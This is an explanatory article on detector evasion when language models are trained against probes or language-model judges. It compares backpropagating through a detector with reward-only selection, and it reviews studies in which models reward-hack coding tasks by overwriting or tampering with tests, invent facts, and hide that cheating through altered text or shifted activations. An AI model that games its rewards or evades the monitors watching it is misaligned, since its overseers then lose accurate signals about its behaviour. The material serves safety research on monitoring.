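# Gradient access and outcome selection as routes to detector evasion

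## Detectors and the four ways to optimize against them

A detector, also called a monitor, is a classifier that scores a language model for unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user, giving harmful advice or cheating on a coding task. Some detectors use the text the model produces, and others use its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Developers use detectors to watch models after release, and researchers have begun to use them in training too, since a score for bad behaviour seems like a useful signal for removing it. But the model's text or activations can change so that the detector misses the behaviour, even though the behaviour remains. This is called detector evasion.

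Training can work against a detector by two routes. With gradient access, the developer backpropagates through the detector, using an algorithm that works backwards from the detector's score to calculate which small change to each of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would lower it. With outcome selection, the developer uses only the detector's scores or verdicts to reward some outputs, discard others or pick the best of several. Researchers still dispute whether the two routes produce different kinds or amounts of evasion. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argued against a common view among safety researchers that training should not use a model's internals. He listed how much harder a detector is to break when no gradients pass through it as one of the unknowns.

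### What detectors are and how to measure them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each token every layer of the model produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations **x** by a fixed list of weights **w**, averages the results over the n tokens and adds a constant b:

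score = σ( (1/n) Σ **w**·**x** + b )

The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Developers find **w** and b by fitting them to examples that people or other models have labelled good or bad. Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed similar probes in Gemini.

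The other detectors need only text. A text classifier is a separate model that developers train on labelled passages to output a score. A language model judge is a general-purpose model that developers prompt with instructions and the passage, taking the score from its reply. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used Qwen3 235B, a large open model, as its judge. The prompt described the task and, in general terms, what cheating looks like, and the judge returned a score from 0 to 10. Changes inside the monitored model can affect either detector's score only by changing the text.

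The detector flags every output that scores above a threshold. Two rates describe how well the threshold works. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a detector gives four deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four deceptive answers and one of the five honest ones, so recall is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random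 honest one. This is true of 17 of the 20 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the thresholds people would want to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to catch false claims in the reports of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained a false claim. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 such runs. The false positive rates are also per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm was probably well above the per-turn rate.

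In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report AUROC, a good measure of whether activations carry any information about lying. They add that a lie detector in real use needs strict limits on false positives, since each one penalizes an honest answer. Those limits are also needed when the detector is used in training. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds for a 5% false positive rate, while Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried rates from 0.01% to 10%. All these figures describe the detector before the model has trained against it, and Wong and colleagues found them a poor guide to how it performs afterwards.

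### The detector as a loss term

The most direct way to use a detector is to add its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and let gradients flow through the detector into the model. A score used this way is an attached score. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models this way to be less harmful and more honest. At each step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a probe scores the activations at every token in the answers, and the loss includes a penalty of 1 + z for each token whose score z is above −1. Backpropagation then adjusts the model so that its activations move towards the side of the boundary that the probe classifies as harmless or honest.

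For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to a token's activations is the weight list **w** itself, up to a scaling factor. Each update therefore contains the exact direction the activations must move to lower the score, at every token where the loss is above zero. The calculation does not depend on whether moving in that direction also makes the answer less harmful.

The method requires a detector that the developer can differentiate and that is connected to the model being trained. A probe on that model's activations meets both conditions, but a human rater or a judge that returns a written number does not.

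### The detector as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the detector. In policy gradient, the common family of reinforcement learning methods, the model (the "policy") samples several outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training step changes the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The step does use gradients, but they are gradients of the probability that the model gives to its own text. The reward only sets how strongly to raise or lower that probability, and a detector score used as the reward is called a detached score.

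Wong and colleagues used this procedure at small scale. Their model, Qwen3-4B, received 16 programming problems per step and wrote 16 answers to each. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for code that compiled, and it lost points if the detector flagged it. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compared each answer with the others to the same problem, reinforced those with above-average rewards and suppressed the rest. The detector thus contributed 256 numbers per step, each of them binary because the standard penalty was all-or-nothing. A developer can make this signal finer. One variant in the same study made the penalty proportional to the detector's score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave every token its own penalty, computed from the probe scores of the tokens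 after it. Even then, the model receives only the size of each penalty and no direction for reducing it, so it can discover a better answer only by sampling one.

A training system can apply a probe to the model's activations while it writes, or run the finished text through a model afterwards and probe those activations. Fel and colleagues distinguish between scoring the current model, a frozen copy of its initial version, and a separate model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own invented facts, using rewards computed from an unchanged copy of the original model. When the probe scores a frozen copy, a change in the trained model's activations does not affect the reward unless the text changes too. If the probe scores the current model instead, its readings can shift between updates as the weights change,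 although the policy gradient contains no term that optimizes for such a shift.

Most reinforcement learning of this kind also includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from its starting point. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity that training maximizes as

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models assign probabilities. It is computed by sampling text from the trained model, taking the logarithm of how many times more likely that text is under the trained model than under the original, and averaging over samples. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the original, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiments it was one of the settings that determined whether training ended in honesty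 or evasion.

The KL penalty depends only on output probabilities, so it doesn't penalize changes in activations that leave those probabilities the same. It therefore restrains evasion through text more directly than evasion through activations. Libon and colleagues pair their probe loss with a related term that keeps the model close to the original on ordinary, harmless exchanges, but this term doesn't penalize such activation changes either.

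### The detector as a filter or a labeller

A developer can also keep the detector out of the reward and use it to select the model's training data. In one version, which they call screening, Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from the training step. A penalty makes flagged answers less likely, whereas screening only prevents them from becoming more likely, because the model learns nothing from them. The model still receives information about the detector, one yes or no per sample, because it trains only on answers the detector passed.

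The detector can also label preference pairs, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and simulated labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless they detect it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. They drew the labels at random, weighted by these values, so an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie rarely did. In training, they used the lie detector, a linear probe, only for this labelling.

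The effect of such labels depends on the training algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to its rejected partner. It uses a fixed set of pairs, and the model generates no new answers during training, so DPO cannot reward a kind of lie that is absent from the data. As an alternative, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the labellers' preferences, and then ran GRPO against it. The detector's judgement then reaches the model being trained indirectly, through the reward model's predictions, but that model can try answers that are not in the dataset.

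### The detector as a selector at inference

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The model generates n outputs for a prompt, the detector scores them, and the user receives the one with the best score. Prasad and colleagues did this with the same probes they had used as rewards. Whenever a monitoring probe flagged a claim as possibly invented, the model wrote n candidate repairs, a majority vote decided whether to retract or correct the claim, and the repair of that type with the best probe score was used. To measure selection by itself, they sampled up to 256 repairs per claim from the original Gemma, which had not been trained on the probe rewards. With 256 samples, selecting by probe score produced successful repairs nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings.

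In best-of-n, the model receives no information from the detector, and its weights don't change between prompts. Selection still favours answers the detector scores well, including those it scores well by mistake. If one draw in a hundred is a bad answer that the detector scores very well, 256 draws will usually include one, though a single draw rarely will. Because the weights are fixed, the same prompt and answer always produce the same activations. Best-of-n can therefore exploit the detector's mistakes only by selecting different text, and cannot cause evasion in which the activations change while the text stays the same.

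### Three reasons for a falling score

A lower detector score after training can mean that the behaviour has improved, as the developer wanted. It can also result from text evasion, in which the model writes different but still bad text that the detector misses, or from activation evasion, in which the model writes the same text with different activations that a probe misses. Other authors call text evasion "semantic evasion" or an "obfuscated policy", and activation evasion "representation evasion" or "obfuscated activations".

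In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, the model could cheat by overwriting the function meant to test its program. Improvement meant solving the problem without overwriting that function. Text evasion appeared in the runs with a language model judge, where the model kept overwriting the tests but added more explanation around the code. In these runs, 29% of the cheating answers had a block of explanatory text after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a detector. Libon and colleagues report what they interpret as activation evasion in runs where the probe stayed fixed throughout training. The model kept complying with harmful requests while its activations crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

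Some results fit none of these descriptions well. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of Libon and colleagues' models gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for very tasty. The answer is harmless and would score as an improvement on any measure of harm, but few developers would want it. When Fel and colleagues trained for much longer than usual against a harmfulness score, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

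To distinguish improvement from evasion, researchers need a measure of the behaviour that does not depend on the detector. Wong and colleagues had an exact measure because they could run the real tests on every program. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to compare the answers with the facts in the prompt, and its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

Separating text evasion from activation evasion requires a different check, which uses the original model that developers normally keep. They feed the trained model's text to the original model and apply the probe to the original's activations. Because the original was never trained against the probe, this gives the score the text would have received before training. The probe scores from the two models, together with a measure of the behaviour, distinguish the cases as follows.

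| Behaviour | Probe score, original model | Probe score, trained model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Low | The behaviour improved |
| Bad | Low | Low | Text evasion |
| Bad | High | Low | Activation evasion |

Real runs can show both kinds of evasion at once. They can be separated by scoring the same answer on the original and trained models and subtracting the first score from the second. If a cheating answer scores 0.6 on the original model and 0.2 on the trained one, the difference of −0.4 is the part due to changed activations. Wong and colleagues call this difference representation drift. The term can also mean any change during training in how activations encode a concept, which can happen without a detector. A negative difference is therefore stronger evidence of evasion if it does not also appear in a comparison run trained on the same task without the detector.

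The check is not useful for judges and text classifiers, which treat the same text the same way whichever model wrote it. It also affects how to read published results, because a study that applies its probe only to the original model's activations can detect only text evasion. Cundy and Gleave report their detector results this way. The lies that escape detection in their experiments are worded in ways that the probe misses even on the original model, and their figures don't show whether the trained models' activations also changed.

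## The case that gradients through a detector cause a different kind of evasion

An attached score and a detached score can come from the same probe and have the same value, but training uses them differently. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) argues that, for standard policy gradient methods, this difference determines which kind of evasion appears. Only an attached score pushes the model directly towards different activations for the same text, so activation evasion should come mainly from attached scores. A detached score can only make some texts more likely and others less likely, so it should cause text evasion.

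### Two terms in the gradient

Let p(y; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the output y, and let c(y; θ) be the penalty that a probe assigns to that output. The weights appear in both. They determine how likely the model is to write y, and they also determine the activations that the probe receives when it does. The expected penalty is the average over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

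C(θ) = Σ p(y; θ) · c(y; θ)

To lower C, training needs its gradient, ∇C, which gives the slope of C with respect to each weight. Every item in the sum is a product of two quantities that depend on θ, so the product rule gives two parts:

∇C = Σ c(y; θ) · ∇p(y; θ) + Σ p(y; θ) · ∇c(y; θ)

Nobody can compute the left-hand sum directly, because a language model has far too many possible outputs. But ∇p equals p · ∇log p, and substituting this turns both sums into averages over outputs that the model actually writes:

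∇C = E[ c(y; θ) · ∇log p(y; θ) ] + E[ ∇c(y; θ) ]

Here E means the average over sampled outputs. We call the part with ∇log p the sampling term and the part with ∇c the activation term. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess et al., 2015) derives the general result for any calculation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2018) works through the same algebra and notes that people often ignore the activation term, because in most problems the cost depends only on the sample and not on the weights.

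When a probe reads the model's own activations, the penalty depends on the model's weights. Fel and colleagues write out the gradient for this case. Their version sums penalties over an output's tokens and can discount later ones, but it has the same two terms. The sampling term changes which outputs the model writes, and the activation term changes the score of a fixed output. Attaching the score keeps both terms. Detaching it makes the training software treat the score as a constant, which keeps only the sampling term.

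The sampling term is the ordinary policy gradient, in which the penalty only multiplies ∇log p(y; θ). GRPO first subtracts the group's average reward, which changes the multiplier but adds no other gradient.

The activation term doesn't involve the probability of y. For a linear probe, it moves the activations against the probe's weights **w**, and it would do so even if the model's text never changed.

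Schulman and colleagues' formalism also shows which detectors the distinction matters for. The activation term can be nonzero only if differentiable steps connect the weights to the score without passing through a random sample. For a probe on the current model, they do so through the activations. A language model judge and a frozen-copy score have no such connection, so their activation term is zero and the sampling term is the entire gradient of the expected penalty.

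A detached score from the current model is therefore an unusual reward, because the model's weights affect it by two paths and training follows only one. Such training can settle at a point where a small change in activations would greatly reduce the penalty, because the update leaves out the effect of that change. Taking more steps does not restore the missing term, so critics who argue that a reward reaches the same optimum as a loss, only more slowly, need some other mechanism that moves the activations.

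The argument also applies to screening and DPO, where the detector determines which gradients of log p enter the update but contributes no gradient of its own.

### A toy example

A model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, is enough to show how the missing term can reverse the result of training. The model can give a good output or a bad one, and it gives the bad one with probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The task pays 1 for the bad output and nothing for the good one, as in a coding task where cheating passes the tests and the honest attempt fails. The probe reads b on the bad output and 0 on the good output, and the penalty equals the score. The expected reward after the penalty is

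J = σ(a) · (1 − b)

Suppose a starts at 0 and b at 2. The model gives the bad output half the time, and each bad output earns 1 − 2 = −1. The slope of J with respect to a is σ(a)(1 − σ(a))(1 − b), which is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. Training therefore lowers a at a rate of 0.25, whether the score is attached or detached, so the bad output becomes less likely.

The activation term, which is the slope with respect to b, is −σ(a), or −0.5. An attached score pushes b down at a rate of 0.5, so training initially lowers the probe's reading twice as fast as it lowers a. Detaching the score removes the push on b.

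The table shows how both versions change over time, assuming that a and b have the same learning rate and that the score cannot fall below 0. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 equal one unit of time.

| Time | Score b, attached | Bad outputs, attached | Score b, detached | Bad outputs, detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
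| 2.2 | 1 | 43% | 2 | 37% |
| 4.4 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | 77% | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 2 | 1% |

In the attached run, the bad output becomes a little rarer while b falls from 2 to 1. At b = 1, the penalty cancels the reward for the bad output. Below 1, the bad output has a positive net reward, the push on a changes sign, and the model ends up giving the bad output almost every time. In the detached run, b stays at 2, so the bad output always has a net reward of −1 and dies out. The average detector score ends close to zero in both runs, so a developer who watched only that score would think both had succeeded.

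An attached score does not always fail this quickly. The push on b is proportional to how often the model gives the bad output, so a penalty that makes the output rare also slows the evasion. If b starts at 5 instead of 2, the share of bad outputs falls below 0.1% before b reaches 1, and b takes more than 1,300 units of time to reach 1 instead of about 2. A real training run would probably have ended by then. The toy example supports the claim that an attached score pushes towards activation evasion from the first step, but how far the evasion gets depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of the run.

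### Rotating the activations

The toy model can change b without changing a. A result about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, shows that a probe's reading can likewise change while the text stays the same. This is not obvious, because in a real network the same weights produce both the text and the activations.

Each layer of a transformer takes its input from a shared list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to the list. Write **x** for this list, and suppose that a layer adds W_out f(W_in **x**), where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Now choose a rotation Q, a matrix that turns every list of numbers without changing its length. Its transpose Qᵀ turns the list back. Replace **x** with Q**x**, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and W_out with Q W_out. The layer then adds

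Q W_out f(W_in Qᵀ Q **x**) = Q W_out f(W_in **x**)

which is its old contribution, rotated. The rotated stream plus a rotated contribution is the old sum, rotated, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer and every layer after it. The final matrix, which converts the stream into word probabilities, can undo the rotation. The model then gives every possible text exactly the same probability as before.

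Transformers also normalize the stream between layers. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the list by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the numbers. Rotation changes that average, so an engineer must rewrite the model in an equivalent RMSNorm form before rotating it (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings (the initial lists for each token), all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. The original theorem is by Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), and engineers rely on it in practice. For example, *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers.

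The rotation changes a probe's score, although it leaves the text unchanged. Take activations with only two numbers, **x** = (2, 0), and a probe with **w** = (1, 0), which gives a score of 2. A quarter turn moves the activations to (0, 2), and the score falls to 0. A model whose stream has 4,096 numbers can rotate it in about 8.4 million independent ways, and nearly all of them change a given probe's score.

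It follows that a reward cannot push the model along such a rotation. Let **v** be the direction in which the weights move when the rotation begins. The probability of every output stays constant along **v**, so the slope of its logarithm is zero there:

**v** · ∇log p(y; θ) = 0 for every output y

The update from a detached score is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it also has no component along **v**. This holds for any rewards, including those a probe computes from the rotated activations. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general version, in which each gradient step is perpendicular to the directions that leave the loss unchanged, even when the steps are finite. The KL penalty adds no push along **v** either. The activation term does push along **v**, towards whichever rotation lowers the penalty, because the rotation changes the score.

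The argument differs slightly between the two kinds of detached score. When the score comes from a frozen copy, a model and its rotated twin receive exactly the same reward, so rotating doesn't increase the reward. When the score comes from the current model, the twin may receive a higher reward, but the update still doesn't push the model toward the twin.

### Where the argument stops

The component along **v** is exactly zero only for plain gradient steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives quantities that such symmetries keep constant throughout training, but only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Adam, which most developers use, rescales each weight's step separately, so the overall step can have a component along **v**. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) examines cases where the learning rule breaks a symmetry of the loss in this way. These effects can move activations, but they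 don't depend on the probe's score, so they should raise it about as often as they lower it.

A trained model would also not evade a probe by rotating the entire network. Fel and colleagues trained their harmlessness models with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's matrices and usually leaves the embeddings and output matrix unchanged, ruling out an exact rotation. The theorem proves that text does not determine activations. Evasion through an attached score requires much less freedom than a full rotation gives, because it needs only some change at the probe's layer that later layers ignore or correct for.

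Shared weights are a more serious limit. Training against a detached score makes an output less likely by changing weights that can also affect the activations for that output, so b can move too. The size and sign of this movement depend on how the weights behind a and b overlap. Suppose that in the toy example every fall of 1 in a also lowers b by 0.5. When a reaches −2, b has fallen to 1, the bad output breaks even, and the detached run stops with 12% of outputs still bad. If the overlap has the opposite sign, b rises as a falls, and the bad output disappears faster than it would without the overlap.

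Side effects of this sort can be large. Fel and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful from harmless activations turned by about 50 degrees in a run with a frozen-copy score, where the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. The original probe still worked nearly as well as before, so most of the change did not affect its performance.

When the score is detached but comes from the current model, such drift can also affect the reward. If the drift happens to lower the score of some bad outputs, those outputs get a higher reward from then on, and the sampling term makes them more common. This reinforces the behaviour that the drift helped to hide, even though the reward did not cause the drift.

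In a coding task, Wong and colleagues used a probe to penalize cheating but passed no gradients through it. The model learned text evasion first, and learned activation evasion only after cheating had become its dominant behaviour. They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach activation evasion, which contradicts the strict view that gradients through the detector are necessary.

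The order of events is also consistent with a milder explanation, that the activation evasion is a side effect of learning to cheat. Once text evasion lets cheating raise the reward, training makes cheating more likely, and the same weight changes may happen to lower the probe's score. In the toy example, this is the case where b starts below 1 and the overlap is negative, so b falls as a rises. If so, a run with no probe in its reward should show the same drift.

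The last limit, which applies to every detached score, is that the argument leaves text evasion open, because the sampling term works by finding different text. The activations at each token depend on the text before it, so a model can lower a probe's score by writing something that changes its later activations. A justification placed before a cheating answer might do this. This counts as text evasion even though the activations are different, because the original model would get a similarly low score on the same text.

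### What the view predicts

The clearest prediction is for a test in which researchers feed the same bad outputs to two models, one trained with the probe's score attached, so that gradients flow through it, and one trained with the score detached. The original probe should miss the outputs in the first model and still flag them in the second.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. They fitted their detectors before training and never updated them. Some detectors were linear, and others were small networks that took in the sequence of activations over a whole answer. After 720 training steps, they passed 553 stored answers, 278 of them cheating, through each trained model.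 In all 12 runs with an attached score, covering four detectors and three random seeds, the detector used in training flagged none of the answers. In the runs with a detached score, the detectors still flagged nearly all the cheating answers and raised few false alarms.

The text was the same in every run, so only the activations can explain the difference. In two of the runs with an attached score, the models almost never cheated, and the detector still failed. The difference therefore doesn't seem to arise because the models trained with detached scores also rarely cheated and so had little cheating text whose activations could change. Ordinary training doesn't seem to be the cause either, since one of the small networks flagged every cheating answer when applied to a model that had learned to cheat with no detector in its training. Because another model wrote the stored answers, the test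 does not measure how well the detectors work on text that the newly trained models would write themselves.

The view also predicts that activation evasion against a linear probe should, at its simplest, shift all the activations by the same amount, because the activation term points along **w** at every token. Suppose bad tokens score 3, good tokens score −3 and the threshold is 0. A shift that lowers every score by 4 leaves them at −1 and −7. The detector now flags nothing, but it still ranks every bad token above every good one, so moving the threshold to −4 would make it flag only the bad tokens again.

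Two findings fit this pattern. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs with an attached score, one of the detectors that stopped raising alarms still had an AUROC above 0.99 on individual tokens. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that a linear direction in the activations still encoded harmfulness after models had evaded a frozen probe by moving their activations across its boundary. A shift alone doesn't explain every result. In Fel and colleagues' runs with attached scores, the original probe also got worse at ranking, though a refitted probe worked well.

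When the scores are detached, a reader should be able to see the evasion in the text, for example as the extra explanations that Wong and colleagues saw in runs with a judge. The original model should also give the evading answers low scores. Computing the detached scores with the current model or a frozen copy should make little difference, because the two can diverge only through drift.

The strongest test of the view would compare runs with a detached score to runs with no detector. If drift comes only from side effects, it should be about the same size in both, and it should lower the probe's score no more in one than in the other. The comparison is fair only if the models behave alike, because a strong penalty changes how often a model cheats, and that change also causes drift. If drift grew with the penalty while behaviour stayed the same, that would be evidence that the reward was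 shaping the activations.

The two routes should also depend differently on the model's samples. An attached score can begin to shift activations as soon as the model produces something the probe penalizes, whereas a detached score can reinforce an evasive text only after the model has written one. In that case, evasion should depend on the variety and number of samples drawn in training.

These predictions don't settle which kind of evasion is worse, and participants in the discussion under Nanda's post disagreed about it. One found training on a probe's output less concerning when no gradients pass through the probe. Another guessed that reinforcement learning would do more damage, because backpropagating through one probe would probably disable only that probe, while evasion learned from a reward would carry over to others. That guess is compatible with the two-term argument, since a shift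 against one probe's weights can leave a probe with different weights unaffected, but a misleading explanation in the text reaches every detector that takes the text as input.

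## The case that score-only training reaches the same evasion more slowly

Reinforcement learning works for goals that have no usable gradient, such as writing a correct proof. One critic of *The Obfuscation Atlas* argues from this that detaching the detector's score, which blocks gradients through the detector, gives no special protection, because most other rewards have no usable gradient either. By this argument, a bad output that earns the task reward and escapes the detector is among the highest-reward outputs available, so training will reinforce it as soon as the model samples it. The critic accepts that backpropagation and reinforcement learning can settle on different solutions, but thinks both can reach detector evasion, with reinforcement learning taking longer.

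The critic doesn't find the delay reassuring. A detached penalty is also slower to remove the bad behaviour that the detector catches, which gives the model more time to sample variants that the detector misses. The published experiments are short and may end before evasion appears. Reinforcement learning has also taught models to solve mathematics problems that, in the critic's view, they could not have solved in 10,000 attempts beforehand. Models should then easily be able to learn an evasion that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. The critic allows one exception, a detector so accurate that the model never samples an output that evades it.

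### The wait for the first undetected output

Let q be the chance that a single output is both bad and undetected. If each training step draws 256 outputs, as in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, the first such output appears after 1/(256q) steps on average. Their runs lasted 400 steps, or 102,400 outputs.

| Undetected bad outputs | Average steps to the first | Chance of at least one in 400 steps |
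|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,900 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 390,000 | 0.1% |

The table supports the complaint about short experiments. Fel and colleagues drew 76,800 outputs in each of their reward hacking runs, so an evasion with a frequency of one in a million would usually be missing from their runs too. Wong and colleagues continued their runs on an easier set of problems to 800 steps and found only minor differences in cheating. But a run twice as long can only be expected to find evasions half as common, so their result is little evidence about a commercial run that might draw hundreds of times as many outputs.

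The value of q depends on how often the model misbehaves and how often the detector misses it. If a model cheats in 1% of its outputs and the detector catches 99% of the cheating, q is 1 in 10,000. Detectors often do much worse. In one task, Wong and colleagues rewarded a model for detailed biographies, and it could raise its reward by inventing facts. Their probe caught 68% of the cheating in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged in training. At that lower rate, a model that cheats in 1% of its outputs would produce an average of nearly two undetected cases in each step of 256 outputs. The wait for discovery is therefore an obstacle only if the detector is far better or the model almost never misbehaves initially.

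A very rare evasion can also be easier to find than its frequency suggests. Suppose it combines four changes to the text, each occurring independently in one output in 100, so that all four occur together in one output in 100 million. If each change lowers the detector's score a little and so raises the reward, training can reinforce them one at a time, and each appears two or three times per step. If only the full combination raises the reward, training has nothing to reinforce until all four occur together, which takes about 390,000 steps. The critic's comparison with mathematics depends on this difference, since models can build up mathematical skill through easier problems. The comparison applies to evasion only where partial evasion also raises the reward, which is more likely with a penalty proportional to the score than with a yes-or-no verdict.

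Score-only training does sometimes fail to discover an exploit. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic with an answer checker that was deliberately made to also accept the result of reading every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit, so training had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying it and made the sums longer. Cheating rose from none of the outputs to all of them in about five steps. The experimenter ran each version only once, and the fault was in the task reward rather than a detector, but score-only training would have to discover a detector's blind spot in the same way.

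### How fast an evasion spreads once it appears

If every training step multiplied the odds of an undetected output by the same factor, the output's initial rarity would matter mainly for finding it in the first place. With a factor of 1.1, an output that starts at 1 in 10,000 reaches even odds after about 97 steps. One that starts 10,000 times rarer, at 1 in 100 million, takes only twice as long, about 193 steps.

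Ordinary policy gradient is less kind to rare outputs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works out the update for a simple policy that chooses among a few actions, each with an adjustable preference θ. The average change in the preference for action i is

Δθᵢ ∝ pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. A rare action gets a small push, however good it is, because the model seldom samples it.

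Suppose that each time the model samples the evasive output, the update doubles its probability. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the first sample takes 39 steps on average, the second another 20, the third another 10, and so on, for a total of about 78 steps. If each sample raises the probability by only 10%, the total is about 430 steps, and at 1% it is about 3,900. Starting from 1 in 100 million multiplies all these totals by 10,000. A lower starting probability therefore lengthens the wait for the first sample and the growth afterward by the same factor, and the growth takes longer than the wait unless each sample at least doubles the probability. Growth is fastest at the end because every increase shortens the wait for the next one, so a run can look safe for most of its length and then change within a few steps. In a large network, growth may also start sooner, since reinforcing one output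 makes similar outputs more likely.

Geodesic also gives the clearest support for a shared optimum. In one version of its model, honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. When cheating starts out rare, the policy first learns to work honestly and then, with enough training, switches to cheating. With the exact gradient and unlimited time, the policy in this model always ends up choosing the action with the highest reward.

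That result assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. With the KL penalty that most developers include, the policy that maximizes R − β · KL gives each output y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

The original probability π₀ remains in the formula, so an evasion's initial rarity affects how common it ends up as well as how quickly it spreads. If β = 0.1 and an undetected cheating output earns 1 point more than everything else, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An evasion that began at 1 in 10,000 ends up in 69% of outputs, but one that began at 1 in 100 million ends up in 0.02%, and more training doesn't change these percentages. Training with an attached score can avoid this limit by changing activations, which the KL penalty doesn't measure, so that a common form of cheating is penalized less. With a KL penalty, the two routes can therefore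 have different optima as well as different speeds.

### Missed outputs that training does not reinforce

The critic's premise that training reinforces every undetected bad output also depends on two conditions. One is that the output receives a higher reward than the average of the outputs it is compared with. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a further version of the arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted an answer only if it came with several lines of working. The model could still write plausible steps and end on the hinted number. Such outputs reached 6% once and then disappeared, while honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. They may have disappeared because honest answers already received the full reward most of the time, which left the disguised ones with little advantage. The experimenter's explanation, that the model hardly ever sampled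 the disguised version, seems less likely because 6% is well above the rates in the table.

The detector's misses must also follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by correctly labeling each answer as cheating or not, then reversing some of the labels at random. At 90% accuracy, such a detector misses one cheating answer in ten, so undetected cheating appears almost as soon as cheating does. Yet the artificial detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as a real probe and a real judge whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

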